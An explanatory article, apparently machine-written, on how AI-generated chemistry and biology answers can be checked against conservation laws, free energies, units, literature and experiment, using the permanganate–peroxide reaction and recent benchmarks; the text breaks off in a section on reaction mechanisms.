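# Checking AI-generated answers in chemistry and biology against physical laws and experimental evidence

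## What makes a scientific answer from an AI reliable?

Assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that developers train on very large amounts of text until they can continue almost any passage plausibly. Chemists and biologists use these assistants to look up facts, predict what a reaction will yield, plan experiments and interpret results. The replies usually read as if a competent colleague had written them, but that says little about whether they are correct, because a false sentence about a molecule can be as fluent as a true one. Errors are also hard to notice because people mostly ask questions whose answers they do not already know.

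Chemistry and biology provide conservation laws, published literature and laboratories for checking AI-generated answers, and computer science provides methods for scoring models on thousands of questions at a time. Both approaches require a clear idea of what can be wrong with an answer, which one ordinary reaction is enough to show.

### One reaction, answered badly in five ways

Potassium permanganate is a deep purple salt. In acid it reacts with hydrogen peroxide, the household disinfectant, and loses its colour. A classroom lesson from the University of Oklahoma's K20 Center explains what happens: the permanganate takes up electrons and becomes nearly colourless manganese ions, while the peroxide gives up electrons and turns into oxygen gas. With sulfuric acid as the acid, the equation is

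2 KMnO₄ + 5 H₂O₂ + 3 H₂SO₄ → 5 O₂ + 2 MnSO₄ + K₂SO₄ + 8 H₂O

The numbers in front of the formulas give the reaction's stoichiometry, the whole-number proportions in which substances react and form. Here, two units of permanganate react with five of peroxide. Suppose someone asks a model for this equation and an explanation of it.

An AI's answer may be unreadable to chemistry software, which often takes in molecules as SMILES, a way of writing a structure as a line of text. Hydrogen peroxide is `OO`, since the software fills in the hydrogens, and oxygen gas is `O=O`. If a model stops one character early and writes `O=`, the double bond has no second atom, and no program can turn the text into a molecule.

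An AI-generated chemical equation can have correct formulas and still not balance. For example, a model that gives every substance a coefficient of 1 might write an equation with one potassium atom before the reaction and two after. This violates mass balance, which requires equal amounts of each element before and after a reaction.

A subtler mistake appears in ChemBuddy's *When the chemical reaction balancing fails*, a page on the limits of the usual balancing methods:

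2 KMnO₄ + H₂O₂ + 3 H₂SO₄ → 3 O₂ + 2 MnSO₄ + K₂SO₄ + 4 H₂O

The equation balances every element and the charge, but its proportions are wrong, because permanganate actually consumes five times as much peroxide as the equation shows.

A model may also give the right equation but explain it wrongly, for example by saying that the oxygen gas comes from the permanganate, which has plenty of oxygen to lose. This is a claim about the reaction mechanism, the sequence of electron movements that turns starting materials into products. The oxygen atoms in the gas actually come from the peroxide, and some laboratory work depends on this. *Hydrogen Peroxide Formation during Ozonation of Olefins and Phenol* (Houska, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) lists acid permanganate among the ways to turn peroxide into oxygen gas before measuring its ratio of heavy to light oxygen atoms. If the gas came from the permanganate,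 researchers could learn nothing about the peroxide from that measurement.

Finally, the model may predict something that an experiment contradicts. Chemists measure peroxide by titration, adding permanganate solution of known strength from a graduated tube until the pink colour stops fading, which marks the end point. Titrations.info's *Permanganometric titration of hydrogen peroxide* recommends a sample of 0.060 to 0.077 grams of peroxide for a 50-millilitre tube and a 0.02-molar solution. With the correct proportions, such a sample reaches its end point at about 40 millilitres. A model using the faulty equation above would predict about 200, and anyone with the equipment could find the error by running the titration.

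### Four layers of reliability

These mistakes occur at different levels. An answer is well-formed if a reader or a program can make out what it asserts. It is lawful if it breaks no physical law that holds in every experiment, such as conservation of atoms, charge or energy. A test for this is called a physical-constraint check. An answer is consistent with known facts if it agrees with established, published findings. It is confirmed by measurement if someone has done the relevant experiment and the result matches.

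Some checks take far more time and effort than others. Software can parse a formula or count atoms in a fraction of a second, a literature search takes longer and requires judgment, and a titration requires a lab bench and a chemist. The software checks are appealing largely because they can run on every answer a model gives.

An AI-generated answer can pass one check and fail the next. `OO` (hydrogen peroxide) and `O=O` (oxygen) are both well-formed SMILES, so a parser won't detect that a model has confused them. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) notes that reaction-prediction programs can likewise produce valid SMILES that violate atom balance. *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* (2026) notes that a prediction can also conserve every atom without any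 workable mechanism from the starting materials to the products, so checking atom balance alone can't distinguish a sound reaction from an invented one.

### Why fluent chemistry can be impossible chemistry

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, adjusting it according to how far each prediction is from the actual text. No step in this training checks whether the atoms in an equation balance. An equation with 4 H₂O where 8 belongs differs from the correct one by a single character and looks just as plausible. A model may well learn to count atoms, since counting helps to predict equations, but training does not require it.

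An AI model can write readable chemical predictions that break conservation laws, even after training on balanced reactions. In *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025) trained Graph2SMILES, a program that reads the starting molecules and writes the products as SMILES, on about 1.4 million balanced single reaction steps. Of its predictions, 68.9% were readable SMILES, but only 31.4% conserved all heavy atoms (every atom except hydrogen), and only 14.3% conserved hydrogens and electrons as well. A second version that spelled out every hydrogen produced readable SMILES more often (77.3%) but did no better at conserving heavy atoms (30.1%).

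Joung sees the same weakness in general-purpose language models, which offer no way to restrict their output to what is physically possible. In MIT's *A new generative AI approach to predicting chemical reactions*, Joung calls their predictions "kind of like alchemy" because atoms appear and disappear in them.

Graph2SMILES is a narrow tool, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often a chat assistant will fail. Direct tests of language models give more mixed results. The chemistry benchmark *ChemDIRT* (2026) includes 100 equations to balance, and three models of the ChemDFM family, which its developers tuned for chemistry, got about 1%, 47% and 58% of them right. None of these is among the leading general models. The spread suggests that training can teach a model to balance equations, and that a model's chemical vocabulary doesn't show whether it has learned to.

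### Necessary and sufficient checks

A check is necessary if every correct answer passes it, so failing it proves an answer wrong. A check is sufficient if only correct answers pass it, so passing it proves an answer right. Counting atoms is a necessary check on any equation presented as complete, but not on a sketch of a reaction, where chemists often leave out by-products such as water. Counting atoms is not sufficient for the permanganate question, because the faulty equation with one peroxide also passes.

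Whether a check is sufficient depends on the question. Dubeau (2027), in *Balancing Chemical Equations*, treats balancing as linear algebra, with one equation for each element and the coefficients as unknowns. For one notoriously awkward set of nine substances, with coefficients up to 1,879, the system has a single solution, apart from multiplying every coefficient by the same number, so an atom count is enough to confirm the coefficients. The permanganate reaction has seven substances and only five elements, which leaves one proportion free, so infinitely many versions balance. Even a unique solution shows only that the atoms balance, and Dubeau warns that this doesn't guarantee a chemist could observe the reaction.

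Building conservation laws into a model rules out a class of errors, but it doesn't identify the true reaction among those that obey the laws. Joung and colleagues' model, FlowER, represents a reaction as electrons moving among a fixed set of atoms, so it cannot lose or invent an atom. Even so, about 5% of its predictions were malformed, such as those containing an oxygen atom with four bonds, and its first choice of pathway matched the recorded one 88.8% of the time. Graph2SMILES did slightly better on first choices, at 92.0%, presumably because a model can rank the right answer first even if the rest of its list is impossible. FlowER did better once each model had two guesses.

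Agreement with published sources is neither necessary nor sufficient for an answer to be reliable, because the sources contain mistakes. The ChemBuddy page that identifies the faulty equation also says, wrongly, that the peroxide's oxygen atoms end up in both water and oxygen gas. In the correct equation, they all go into the gas. Five peroxide molecules contain ten oxygen atoms, as do the five molecules of gas, and the permanganate's eight oxygen atoms account for the eight molecules of water. A reader who checked a correct explanation against that page would reject the explanation. A careful measurement comes closer to being sufficient, but only for the claim it tests. A titration that ends at 40 millilitres establishes the reacting proportions but not the origin of the gas, which chemists need isotopes to determine.

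### Benchmarks, graders and reference answers

Researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, to measure how often a model is right. Most questions have a reference answer that is assumed to be correct. A grader decides whether the model's reply is right. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model, called a judge model.

Even simple grading requires deciding how close a numerical answer must be to count as correct. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026), a benchmark of 4,100 school-level questions, scores numerical answers both by exact match and with a 10% tolerance. If the reference answer is 2.5, a reply of 2.4 is correct only under the second rule.

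Early benchmarks avoided most such trouble by offering options to choose from. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChemBench, in which 2,544 of the 2,788 questions are multiple-choice. A program extracted the letter or number from each reply, with a language model as a fallback, and partly correct answers earned no credit. The researchers also tested 19 chemists on a subset of 236 questions. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist, but only 22% on predicting the number of signals in a molecule's nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, a standard tool for working out structures. The chemists saw a drawing of the molecule, while the models saw only its SMILES. Across the benchmark, scores did not depend on how complicated the molecules were. Mirza and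 colleagues took this as a sign that the models relied on similarity to their training data and may not have been reasoning about structure at all.

Calibration is the match between how confident an answerer is and how often it is right. On one set of questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 rated its confidence at 1 out of 5 for the one question it got right and at 4 for the six it got wrong, so a user who trusted the confident answers would have been misled every time.

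All the models in that study are now old, and multiple-choice tests have become less useful. On GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, human experts average around 65%, while two models from 2025 reached 84.5% and 87.7%, according to *MolProphecy*. A test on which models beat the experts can measure little further progress, and with four options a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, therefore had models write short answers to 816 questions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, got 50% to 57% right, compared with 3% to 7% for non-reasoning models.

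Newer benchmarks set open-ended research tasks that can't be answered with a letter or number. Suppose the task is to propose a way of converting traces of peroxide into oxygen gas for isotope analysis. Permanganate works and has support in the literature, but it requires several litres of sample and laborious purification. The enzyme catalase converts only half of the peroxide. Houska and colleagues chose hypochlorous acid, which converts nearly all of it in a 20-millilitre vial. Proposing permanganate would not be wrong, but it would not be the best answer. Graders often score such answers with a rubric, a list of separate criteria that each earn points. One criterion might be a reaction that works, and another a yield high enough to measure.

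A "wrong" mark can result from a model error, a benchmark error or a grader error. If the model gives the permanganate equation with one peroxide, that is a model error. If the benchmark's reference answer contains that faulty equation, a correct reply loses the point because of a benchmark error. A grader error is a misjudgment of a reply when the question and the reference answer are sound. For example, *Methods for Measuring the pH Value, Concentration, and Decomposition of Hydrogen Peroxide*, from the manufacturer Evonik, gives the permanganate reaction with four units of sulfuric acid and with potassium hydrogen sulfate, KHSO₄, among the products. The equation balances and has the usual ratio of permanganate to peroxide, but a program that compared it character by character with the usual version would mark it wrong.

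Benchmark errors and grader errors together create a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect answerer could reach. Joung and colleagues marked this ceiling on their results chart. In their test data, the same starting materials can give several valid products, depending for instance on which acid or base is present, but only one recorded product counts as correct, so a perfect predictor would still score below 100%.

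## Which errors do conservation laws, energies and units expose?

Checks against physical constraints do not need a reference answer. A program that can read chemical formulas can count the atoms in an equation that nobody has written down before, and similar programs can test a molecule, a recipe or a single number. However, several different answers often pass these checks. For chemical equations, linear algebra shows exactly when this happens.

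### Balancing as linear algebra

The atoms in a reaction can be counted in a table, or matrix, A, with one column for each substance and one row for each element. Each entry is the number of atoms of the element in one unit of the substance. The reaction's coefficients form a list v, negative for substances used up and positive for substances made. Multiplying each entry in a row by the matching coefficient and adding the results gives the net change in that element, so the equation balances when every row comes to zero, or Av = 0. The null space of A is the set of all lists v that satisfy this condition.

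Charge must be balanced separately from atoms. For the reaction of copper metal with silver ions in solution, the equation Cu + Ag⁺ → Cu²⁺ + Ag has one copper and one silver on each side, but the total charge rises from +1 to +2. Yilmaz, Kozub and Kozub (2025), in *A Vector-Based Algorithm for Generating Complete Balanced Reaction Sets*, add a charge condition whenever a reaction contains ions or free electrons. With that condition, the copper equation balances correctly as Cu + 2 Ag⁺ → Cu²⁺ + 2 Ag.

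Some equations can't be balanced with any coefficients except zeros. In an example from ChemBuddy, sodium sulfate (Na₂SO₄) breaks down into sodium oxide (Na₂O) and sulfur dioxide (SO₂), which leaves one of the four oxygen atoms unaccounted for. Either the reaction is impossible or the writer has left out a substance. A coefficient can also have the wrong sign. If hydrogen peroxide is said to turn into water and hydrogen gas, the only solution gives hydrogen a negative coefficient, so the reaction would have to consume hydrogen.

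When solutions exist, the number of independent ones equals the number of substances minus the number of independent rows. Yilmaz and colleagues include the reaction of permanganate with oxalic acid, which has seven substances, six elements and only one balanced equation. Replacing the oxalic acid with hydrogen peroxide removes the carbon row from the table, so there are two independent solutions.

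### The permanganate reaction in full

For permanganate and peroxide in sulfuric acid, the table looks like this:

| | KMnO₄ | H₂O₂ | H₂SO₄ | K₂SO₄ | MnSO₄ | H₂O | O₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| O | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

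The charge row is empty because every formula describes a neutral substance. Both of these equations pass:

2 KMnO₄ + 5 H₂O₂ + 3 H₂SO₄ → K₂SO₄ + 2 MnSO₄ + 8 H₂O + 5 O₂

2 KMnO₄ + 3 H₂O₂ + 3 H₂SO₄ → K₂SO₄ + 2 MnSO₄ + 6 H₂O + 4 O₂

With reactants negative and products positive, the coefficients are (−2, −5, −3, 1, 2, 8, 5) for the five-peroxide equation and (−2, −3, −3, 1, 2, 6, 4) for the three-peroxide equation. The oxygen row is −8 − 10 − 12 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 10 = 0 for the first and −8 − 6 − 12 + 4 + 8 + 6 + 8 = 0 for the second. The other rows also sum to zero.

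Subtracting one list from the other shows where the freedom comes from. What remains is (0, −2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1), which is the equation 2 H₂O₂ → 2 H₂O + O₂. This is peroxide decomposing by itself, a real reaction that the enzyme catalase speeds up. Since it balances alone, anyone can add any amount of it to the permanganate equation, or take some away, and the sum will still balance. Every equation with two units of permanganate therefore has the form

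2 KMnO₄ + n H₂O₂ + 3 H₂SO₄ → K₂SO₄ + 2 MnSO₄ + (n + 3) H₂O + ½(n + 5) O₂

The correct equation has n = 5, and the faulty one with a single peroxide has n = 1.

*Analysis of an Oxygen Bleach* (Copper and Koubek, 2001) describes a student experiment based on this ambiguity. Students balance the equation twice, assuming first that the oxygen gas comes from the peroxide and then that it comes from the permanganate. In the second case, all eight oxygen atoms in two permanganate ions leave as four molecules of gas, the peroxide's oxygen goes into water, and the result is the three-peroxide equation. The students then titrate a peroxide solution of known strength to find out which equation is right. A sample that needs 40 millilitres of permanganate under the correct equation would need about 67 under the three-peroxide one.

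Counting electrons gives the right ratio of peroxide to permanganate without a titration. Each manganese atom takes up five electrons, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Redox Titration of Peroxide With Permanganate*, and each peroxide molecule gives up two when it becomes oxygen gas, according to Titrations.info. Two manganese atoms need ten electrons, so five peroxide molecules must react with them, since three would supply only six.

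Any equation that balances atoms and charge also balances electrons in total. This includes the three-peroxide version, where the missing four electrons would have to come from oxygen atoms in the permanganate, the sulfate or the water. The electron count excludes that version only because chemists know that peroxide is the sole electron donor in this flask. The same knowledge can be added to the matrix by splitting the oxygen row in two, one row for oxygen that starts in peroxide and ends in gas, and one for all other oxygen. The matrix then has six independent rows, and n = 5 is the only solution.

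Choosing the simplest equation would not identify the correct one. When several equations balance, Yilmaz and colleagues' program reports the one with the smallest sum of coefficients, purely as a convention. Here the coefficients add up to 16 for the one-peroxide equation, 21 for the three-peroxide equation and 26 for the correct one.

The same reactants and products can also have several balanced equations because more than one reaction is taking place. According to ChemBuddy, potassium chlorate and hydrochloric acid undergo two reactions at once, one making chlorine and the other mostly chlorine dioxide. No single set of coefficients describes the mixture, so if a question asks for one, the question is flawed and a model that answers it has not necessarily made a mistake.

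On *ChemDIRT*'s equation-balancing questions, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 87.5%, GPT-5.6 Luna 74.5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 59.5%, all higher than any of the ChemDFM models. Three models with special chemistry training (ChemLLM, ChemVLM-8B and RetroDFM-R) got none right, while Qwen2, an older general model, got 82%. GPT-5.6 Luna's score had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the test conditions, which included different wordings of the question. None of the three commercial models is its maker's strongest, so the best current systems probably do better. A short program can solve any of these questions that has a unique answer, so an assistant that can run code has little reason to guess the coefficients.

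*ChemDIRT* also shows how partial credit can hide a broken conservation law. In one task, models predict the molecular formula of a reaction's product. ChemDFM-R got none of the 100 formulas exactly right, yet it scored 0.995 out of 1 on cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the elements and ignores the totals. Benzene (C₆H₆) and acetylene (C₂H₂), for example, match perfectly on this measure.

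### Formulas and molecules that cannot exist

Some molecular formulas can be ruled out without drawing a structure. For a neutral molecule made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, with all its electrons in pairs, the number of rings plus extra bonds equals (2C + 2 + N − H) / 2, where the letters stand for the numbers of atoms and a double bond counts as one extra bond. Nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, is C₆H₆N₂O, which gives 5, matching its one ring, three double bonds within the ring and one double bond to oxygen. If a model wrote C₆H₅N₂O, the result would be 5.5, so a neutral molecule with that formula would have to be a radical, a usually short-lived species with an unpaired electron.

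A structure allows a stricter test. In ordinary organic molecules, a carbon atom has four bonds, a neutral nitrogen atom three and a neutral oxygen atom two; these numbers are called valences. RDKit, a free chemistry library, reads a structure written as a SMILES string, checks the number of bonds at each atom against the permitted valences, and then fills in the missing hydrogens. It accepts `CC(C)(C)C` (neopentane), in which the central carbon is bonded to four others, but rejects `CC(C)(C)(C)C`, in which the central carbon has five bonds. A program that checked only brackets and symbols would accept both strings, because both are grammatically valid.

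Passing a valence check is weak evidence that a molecule is stable. A chain of ten oxygen atoms with a hydrogen at each end, `OOOOOOOOOO`, passes but is too unstable to store. The check can also reject a real molecule because of a notation error. Tetramethylammonium, a common positive ion, has a nitrogen atom with four bonds. It passes when written with its charge, `C[N+](C)(C)C`, but fails if the model omits the plus sign.

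Software that computes properties from a molecule's structure can also be used to test AI models. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 5,111 questions about 849 molecules, with every answer computed by RDKit programs. Some questions ask a model to count a feature, such as rings, carbon atoms or ketone groups. Others ask for the positions of the atoms involved, which is harder to get right by luck. A model may guess that a molecule has six hydrogen-bond acceptors (atoms that can attract a hydrogen from another molecule), but it is unlikely to guess which six. A third type asks the model to write a molecule that meets stated conditions. RDKit can test whatever the model writes, so no list of correct molecules is needed.

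The questions vary in difficulty in three ways. The molecules range from simple to complex, a question can ask for one, two, three or five things at a time, and the same molecule can be written as different SMILES strings. Nicotinamide is `NC(=O)c1cccnc1` in the standard form, but `c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O` describes the same molecule. A model that works out the structure should give the same answers for both, so a lower score on the non-standard form suggests that it has memorized the familiar strings.

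Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 models and concluded that understanding of structure "remains a critical bottleneck". They acknowledge that ordinary software solves the tasks trivially, which they consider the point. The tasks test a minimum level of competence, and a model that falls below it while scoring well on toxicity or solubility is probably exploiting patterns in those datasets. An assistant that calls RDKit would solve the tasks easily, so a MolecularIQ score describes a model without tools better than the product a chemist uses. The computed answers also depend on how the software defines some features. The number of carbon atoms is unambiguous, but chemists define "hydrogen-bond acceptor" in different ways, and RDKit's counts reflect only one definition.

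### Recipes that contain the right atoms

A recipe for a solid material such as a ceramic lists the starting powders, called precursors, and the order of steps such as mixing, heating and shaping. In *MSP-LLM*, Noh, Na and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 10,851 published syntheses to write such recipes from only the target material's formula and brief context. One target is La₁.₂Ca₁.₈Mn₂O₇, an oxide of lanthanum, calcium and manganese. Its published precursors are calcium carbonate, lanthanum oxide and manganese dioxide.

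Two checks apply to the precursors. Element coverage asks whether they contain every element the target needs. Mass balance asks whether some set of proportions gives a balanced reaction. The example passes both if the furnace can release gas:

0.6 La₂O₃ + 1.8 CaCO₃ + 2 MnO₂ → La₁.₂Ca₁.₈Mn₂O₇ + 1.8 CO₂ + 0.3 O₂

For targets that the models had not seen in training, the first suggested recipe covered the elements in 99.6% of cases and allowed a balanced reaction in 99.3% or 99.4%, depending on the base model. But it named exactly the published precursors only about 72% of the time, and matched both the precursors and the order of the steps less than 7% of the time. With ten attempts, the models matched the precursors about 96% of the time and the whole recipe about 23%.

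Noh and colleagues caution that a recipe must pass their checks but may still fail in the laboratory, and that the checks do not validate the order of the steps. A pass rate above 99% also means that the checks hardly separate good suggestions from bad ones. For example, replacing the calcium carbonate with calcium oxide still gives a balanced reaction, with less gas. But the two mixtures need different procedures, because a carbonate usually needs an early heating step to drive off its carbon dioxide and an oxide doesn't. With one of the base models, about half the test cases had the right precursors and the wrong steps even after ten attempts. A separate model that filled in the heating temperatures missed the published values by 135 °C on average, an error that counting atoms cannot detect.

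The 7% figure, by contrast, is probably too harsh, because chemists can often make a material in several ways and an exact match accepts only the one that the paper reported. Noh and colleagues also tried a looser standard, which counted a recipe as right if its precursors supplied nearly all the required elements and its steps overlapped by at least 80% with the published ones. Under one version of this standard, the success rate after ten attempts rose from 23% to 73%. Neither standard shows what share of the recipes would work, since nobody made the materials.

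### Reactions that balance but will not run

Suppose a model proposes that a catalyst will split water at room temperature, with no other source of energy:

2 H₂O → 2 H₂ + O₂

The atoms balance, but the standard free-energy change, ΔG°, shows that the reaction would barely proceed. ΔG° indicates how far a reaction tends to run when it starts from standard concentrations and pressures, and a positive value favours the starting materials over the products. For this reaction at 25 °C, ΔG° is about +474 kJ for two moles of water. The equilibrium constant K, the ratio of products to starting materials at which the reaction settles, equals e^(−ΔG°/RT), where R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin (here 298). The exponent is about −191, which makes K about 10⁻⁸³, so practically no water would split. A catalyst changes only how quickly a reaction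 approaches equilibrium, so it can't make the proposed reaction work.

Free energies would not have settled the permanganate question. Standard electrode potentials, which measure how strongly substances attract electrons, give free energy changes of roughly −790 kJ for the five-peroxide equation, −580 kJ for the three-peroxide one and −370 kJ for the one-peroxide one. All three are negative, so all three reactions are energetically possible. An energy check can rule out a reaction that would have to raise the free energy, but it cannot identify which of several energetically possible reactions actually occurs.

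Tests of whether language models can do such calculations mostly come from engineering. *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics* (2025) reports that none of five models tested in late 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could satisfactorily solve its advanced problems. Models have improved quickly since then. *ThermoQA* (Düzkar, 2026) contains 293 problems with numerical answers computed by CoolProp, a library of fluid properties. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.1%, GPT-5.4 93.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92.5%.

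The problems have three levels: looking up a property of a fluid, analysing one component, and analysing a whole cycle, such as that of a gas-turbine power plant. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell only 2.8 percentage points between levels, while that of a model from MiniMax fell 32.5. Düzkar concludes that memorising properties is not the same as reasoning about them. The fluids are water, a refrigerant and air, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model would notice an impossible chemical reaction.

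### Units, magnitudes and yields

A reaction that can run may still run very slowly. The Arrhenius equation gives its rate constant as k = A·e^(−Ea/RT), where Ea is the activation energy, the energy barrier the molecules must get over, and A reflects how often they collide in the right way. With a barrier of 50 kJ per mole at 298 K, the exponent is −50,000 / (8.314 × 298), or about −20, and the exponential factor is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. A model that enters 50 without converting kilojoules to joules gets an exponent of −0.02 and an exponential factor of 0.98, so its predicted rate is more than 500 million times too high.

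Software that carries units through a calculation catches this slip, because the kilojoules and joules in the exponent don't cancel but leave a factor of 1,000. A person can catch it by checking what the answer implies. A factor of 0.98 means the barrier hardly matters, so warming the mixture by ten degrees would change the rate by less than a tenth of one per cent. With the correct factor, the rate nearly doubles, as chemists expect of many reactions.

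*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes work in which language models helped to build simulations of a gas flowing through a tube and leaving a deposit. A Claude model took the molar mass of carbon as 12 kilograms per mole instead of 0.012, which made a calculation wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The same model also used the reciprocal of the molar mass in a density formula instead of the molar mass itself. Comparing the units on each side exposes the inverted formula, because its result isn't a density. The figure of 12 has the right units, so only a check of its magnitude exposes it, because no element's molar mass reaches 0.3 kilograms per mole.

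A GPT model in the same work set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second, when it should have been 3.45. The stated flow was 100.5 cubic centimetres a minute, measured at standard conditions, and the gas expands about a thousandfold at the much lower pressure in the one-inch-wide tube. Nobody noticed the error until thirteen prompts later. It was corrected by recalculating the speed independently from the flow, pressure, temperature and tube width, which is often the only way to catch a wrong number with plausible units and a plausible size.

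Some models often give answers that are wrong by a power of ten. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) posed problems with the same quantity written in different ways. A Mistral model answered about 70% correctly when the unit changed. Of its 301 errors, 265 were too large or too small by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. A model could make such errors by, for example, calculating in milligrams and reporting the number as grams, though the researchers note that the cause can't be determined from outputs alone. The result covers only four kinds of problem.

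Models may also be less likely to catch unit errors than arithmetic errors. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in chains of reasoning and had models continue from them. The models often rechecked the work after an arithmetic error but frequently continued past a unit error without mentioning it. In one case, GPT-4o mini used a wrongly converted value to reach its final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were mostly unaffected, so only some models have this weakness.

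Other evidence suggests that units are a minor problem. In *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark on the physics of solids and liquids, unit errors made up less than 2% of the models' mistakes, while misapplied concepts and faulty mathematics made up most of them. GPT-4o classified the mistakes and may have counted some unit errors as mathematical ones. Even so, a model can easily make scientific errors while using units correctly.

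Published papers contain unit errors too, and a model can occasionally find one. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 noticed one while reviewing a paper on porous crystals. One compound's listed surface area was 10,000 times smaller than those of all the related compounds, which is the ratio of a square metre to a square centimetre. The benchmark's researchers saw no other case of a model finding a genuine error missing from their own list. Comparison with similar compounds exposed the error, since the figure was not impossible in itself.

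Conversion tools help check answers given in unexpected units. In an example from *CoSineVerifier* (2025), a judge model compared a reply of −7.00 kJ per mole with a reference answer of 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole. It called a program that converted 7 kJ to about 4.37 × 10²² electronvolts, and it correctly marked the reply wrong. The model dropped the minus sign when it called the program, which did not affect this verdict but could lead it to accept a reply with the right size and the wrong sign.

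Software can also check whether an answer uses the unit the question asked for, which is separate from whether the answer is correct. *SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores scientific correctness and instruction following separately, and counts units among the instructions. On chemistry questions, GPT-5.2 followed every instruction in 46% of cases, and the other commercial models did so in 26% to 33%. These figures also cover instructions about things like format and the number of decimal places, so they are weak evidence about units alone. A correct energy given in kilocalories instead of the requested kilojoules still causes trouble if the next step in a program expects kilojoules.

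Yields offer another simple test. The percentage yield compares the amount of product obtained with the largest amount that the starting materials could give. A sample of 0.068 grams of peroxide contains 2 millimoles, which can produce at most 2 millimoles of oxygen gas under the correct permanganate equation, or about 48 millilitres at room temperature. If a model reports 64 millilitres, that implies an impossible yield of 133%. The model may have used the three-peroxide equation, which predicts 64 millilitres. The test therefore needs the correct equation, because checking the answer against the three-peroxide equation would give a yield of 100%.

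Chemists sometimes record yields above 100%, usually because the product is still wet, contains leftover solvent or salt, or was weighed on a badly calibrated balance. A model's summary of a real experiment may therefore accurately report a flawed measurement, but a predicted yield above 100% is an error.

### When a correct answer fails the check

An atom count raises a false alarm when a chemist has left out a by-product. For example, many chemists would write that acetic acid and ethanol make ethyl acetate and leave out the water, so the left side has two more hydrogen atoms and one more oxygen atom than the right. A program can accept the equation if the missing atoms make up a common by-product such as water, carbon dioxide or hydrogen chloride. But the program would then also accept a wrong answer in which an alcohol loses water to form a double bond when it should have stayed unchanged.

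Databases of reactions have the same gaps. Many entries list the main product and omit the rest, so a strict atom count would reject much of the evidence that models learn from. *CompleteRXN* (2026) compares programs that fill in the missing substances. A neural network with constraints on its output did better than both the same network without them and a conventional algorithm. All three did worse as more of the equation was missing and as reactions differed more from the training examples. Yilmaz and colleagues mention audits that found widespread imbalances in biochemical databases too, often because the entries describe compounds incompletely. Small imbalances in these databases can spoil a model of a cell's whole metabolism.

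Different equations for the same reaction can also appear to conflict. Evonik's permanganate equation differs from the usual one only by K₂SO₄ + H₂SO₄ → 2 KHSO₄, so a program that required potassium sulfate as a product would wrongly reject it.

Energy checks can go wrong when they ignore a reaction's temperature and concentrations. Standard tables mostly give values for 25 °C. At that temperature, the breakdown of calcium carbonate into calcium oxide and carbon dioxide has a ΔG° of about +130 kJ per mole, so a simple check would reject the first heating step of many ceramics recipes. But the breakdown runs readily at around 900 °C, and the escape of the gas helps it continue. A reaction with a positive ΔG° can still proceed if something keeps removing its products.

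Outside energy can also drive a reaction. Water essentially doesn't split in a closed flask at room temperature, but industrial plants split it with an electric current. Dividing the same +474 kJ among the four electrons transferred gives a minimum voltage of about 1.23 volts. The free energy therefore rules out a model's proposal to split water at 1.0 volt, but not at 1.8 volts.

Living cells drive energetically unfavorable reactions by coupling them to favorable ones. Attaching a phosphate group to glucose, the first step in breaking down sugar, has a standard free-energy change of about +14 kJ per mole and an equilibrium constant K of around 0.004. The enzyme takes the phosphate from ATP, the cell's energy carrier, whose breakdown releases about 30 kJ per mole. The combined change is about −17 kJ per mole, which raises K to roughly 800. A program that tested the glucose step alone would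 mark a correct textbook answer wrong, so it has to add up the energies of all the reactions the enzyme couples before it applies the rule.

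## Can software check a reaction mechanism step by step?

A model that already has the product of a reaction can work backwards to write a plausible account of how it forms. Each intermediate molecule may look reasonable and the last line will be correct, but the electron movements in one step may not produce the molecule that the next step starts from. Shao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *UMR*, call such an account a spurious mechanism. Grading the product or balancing the overall equation can't detect it. A program can check the steps only if the mechanism is in a form that it can execute.

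### Two electron movements

Ammonia (NH₃) reacts with methyl bromide (CH₃Br) to give a methylammonium ion (CH₃NH₃⁺) and a bromide ion (Br⁻). Chemists draw the mechanism with curved arrows that show where electrons start and end up. One arrow runs from nitrogen's unshared pair of electrons to the carbon, where the pair forms a new bond. The other runs from the carbon–bromine bond to the bromine, which leaves with that bond's electrons. Both movements happen at the same time.

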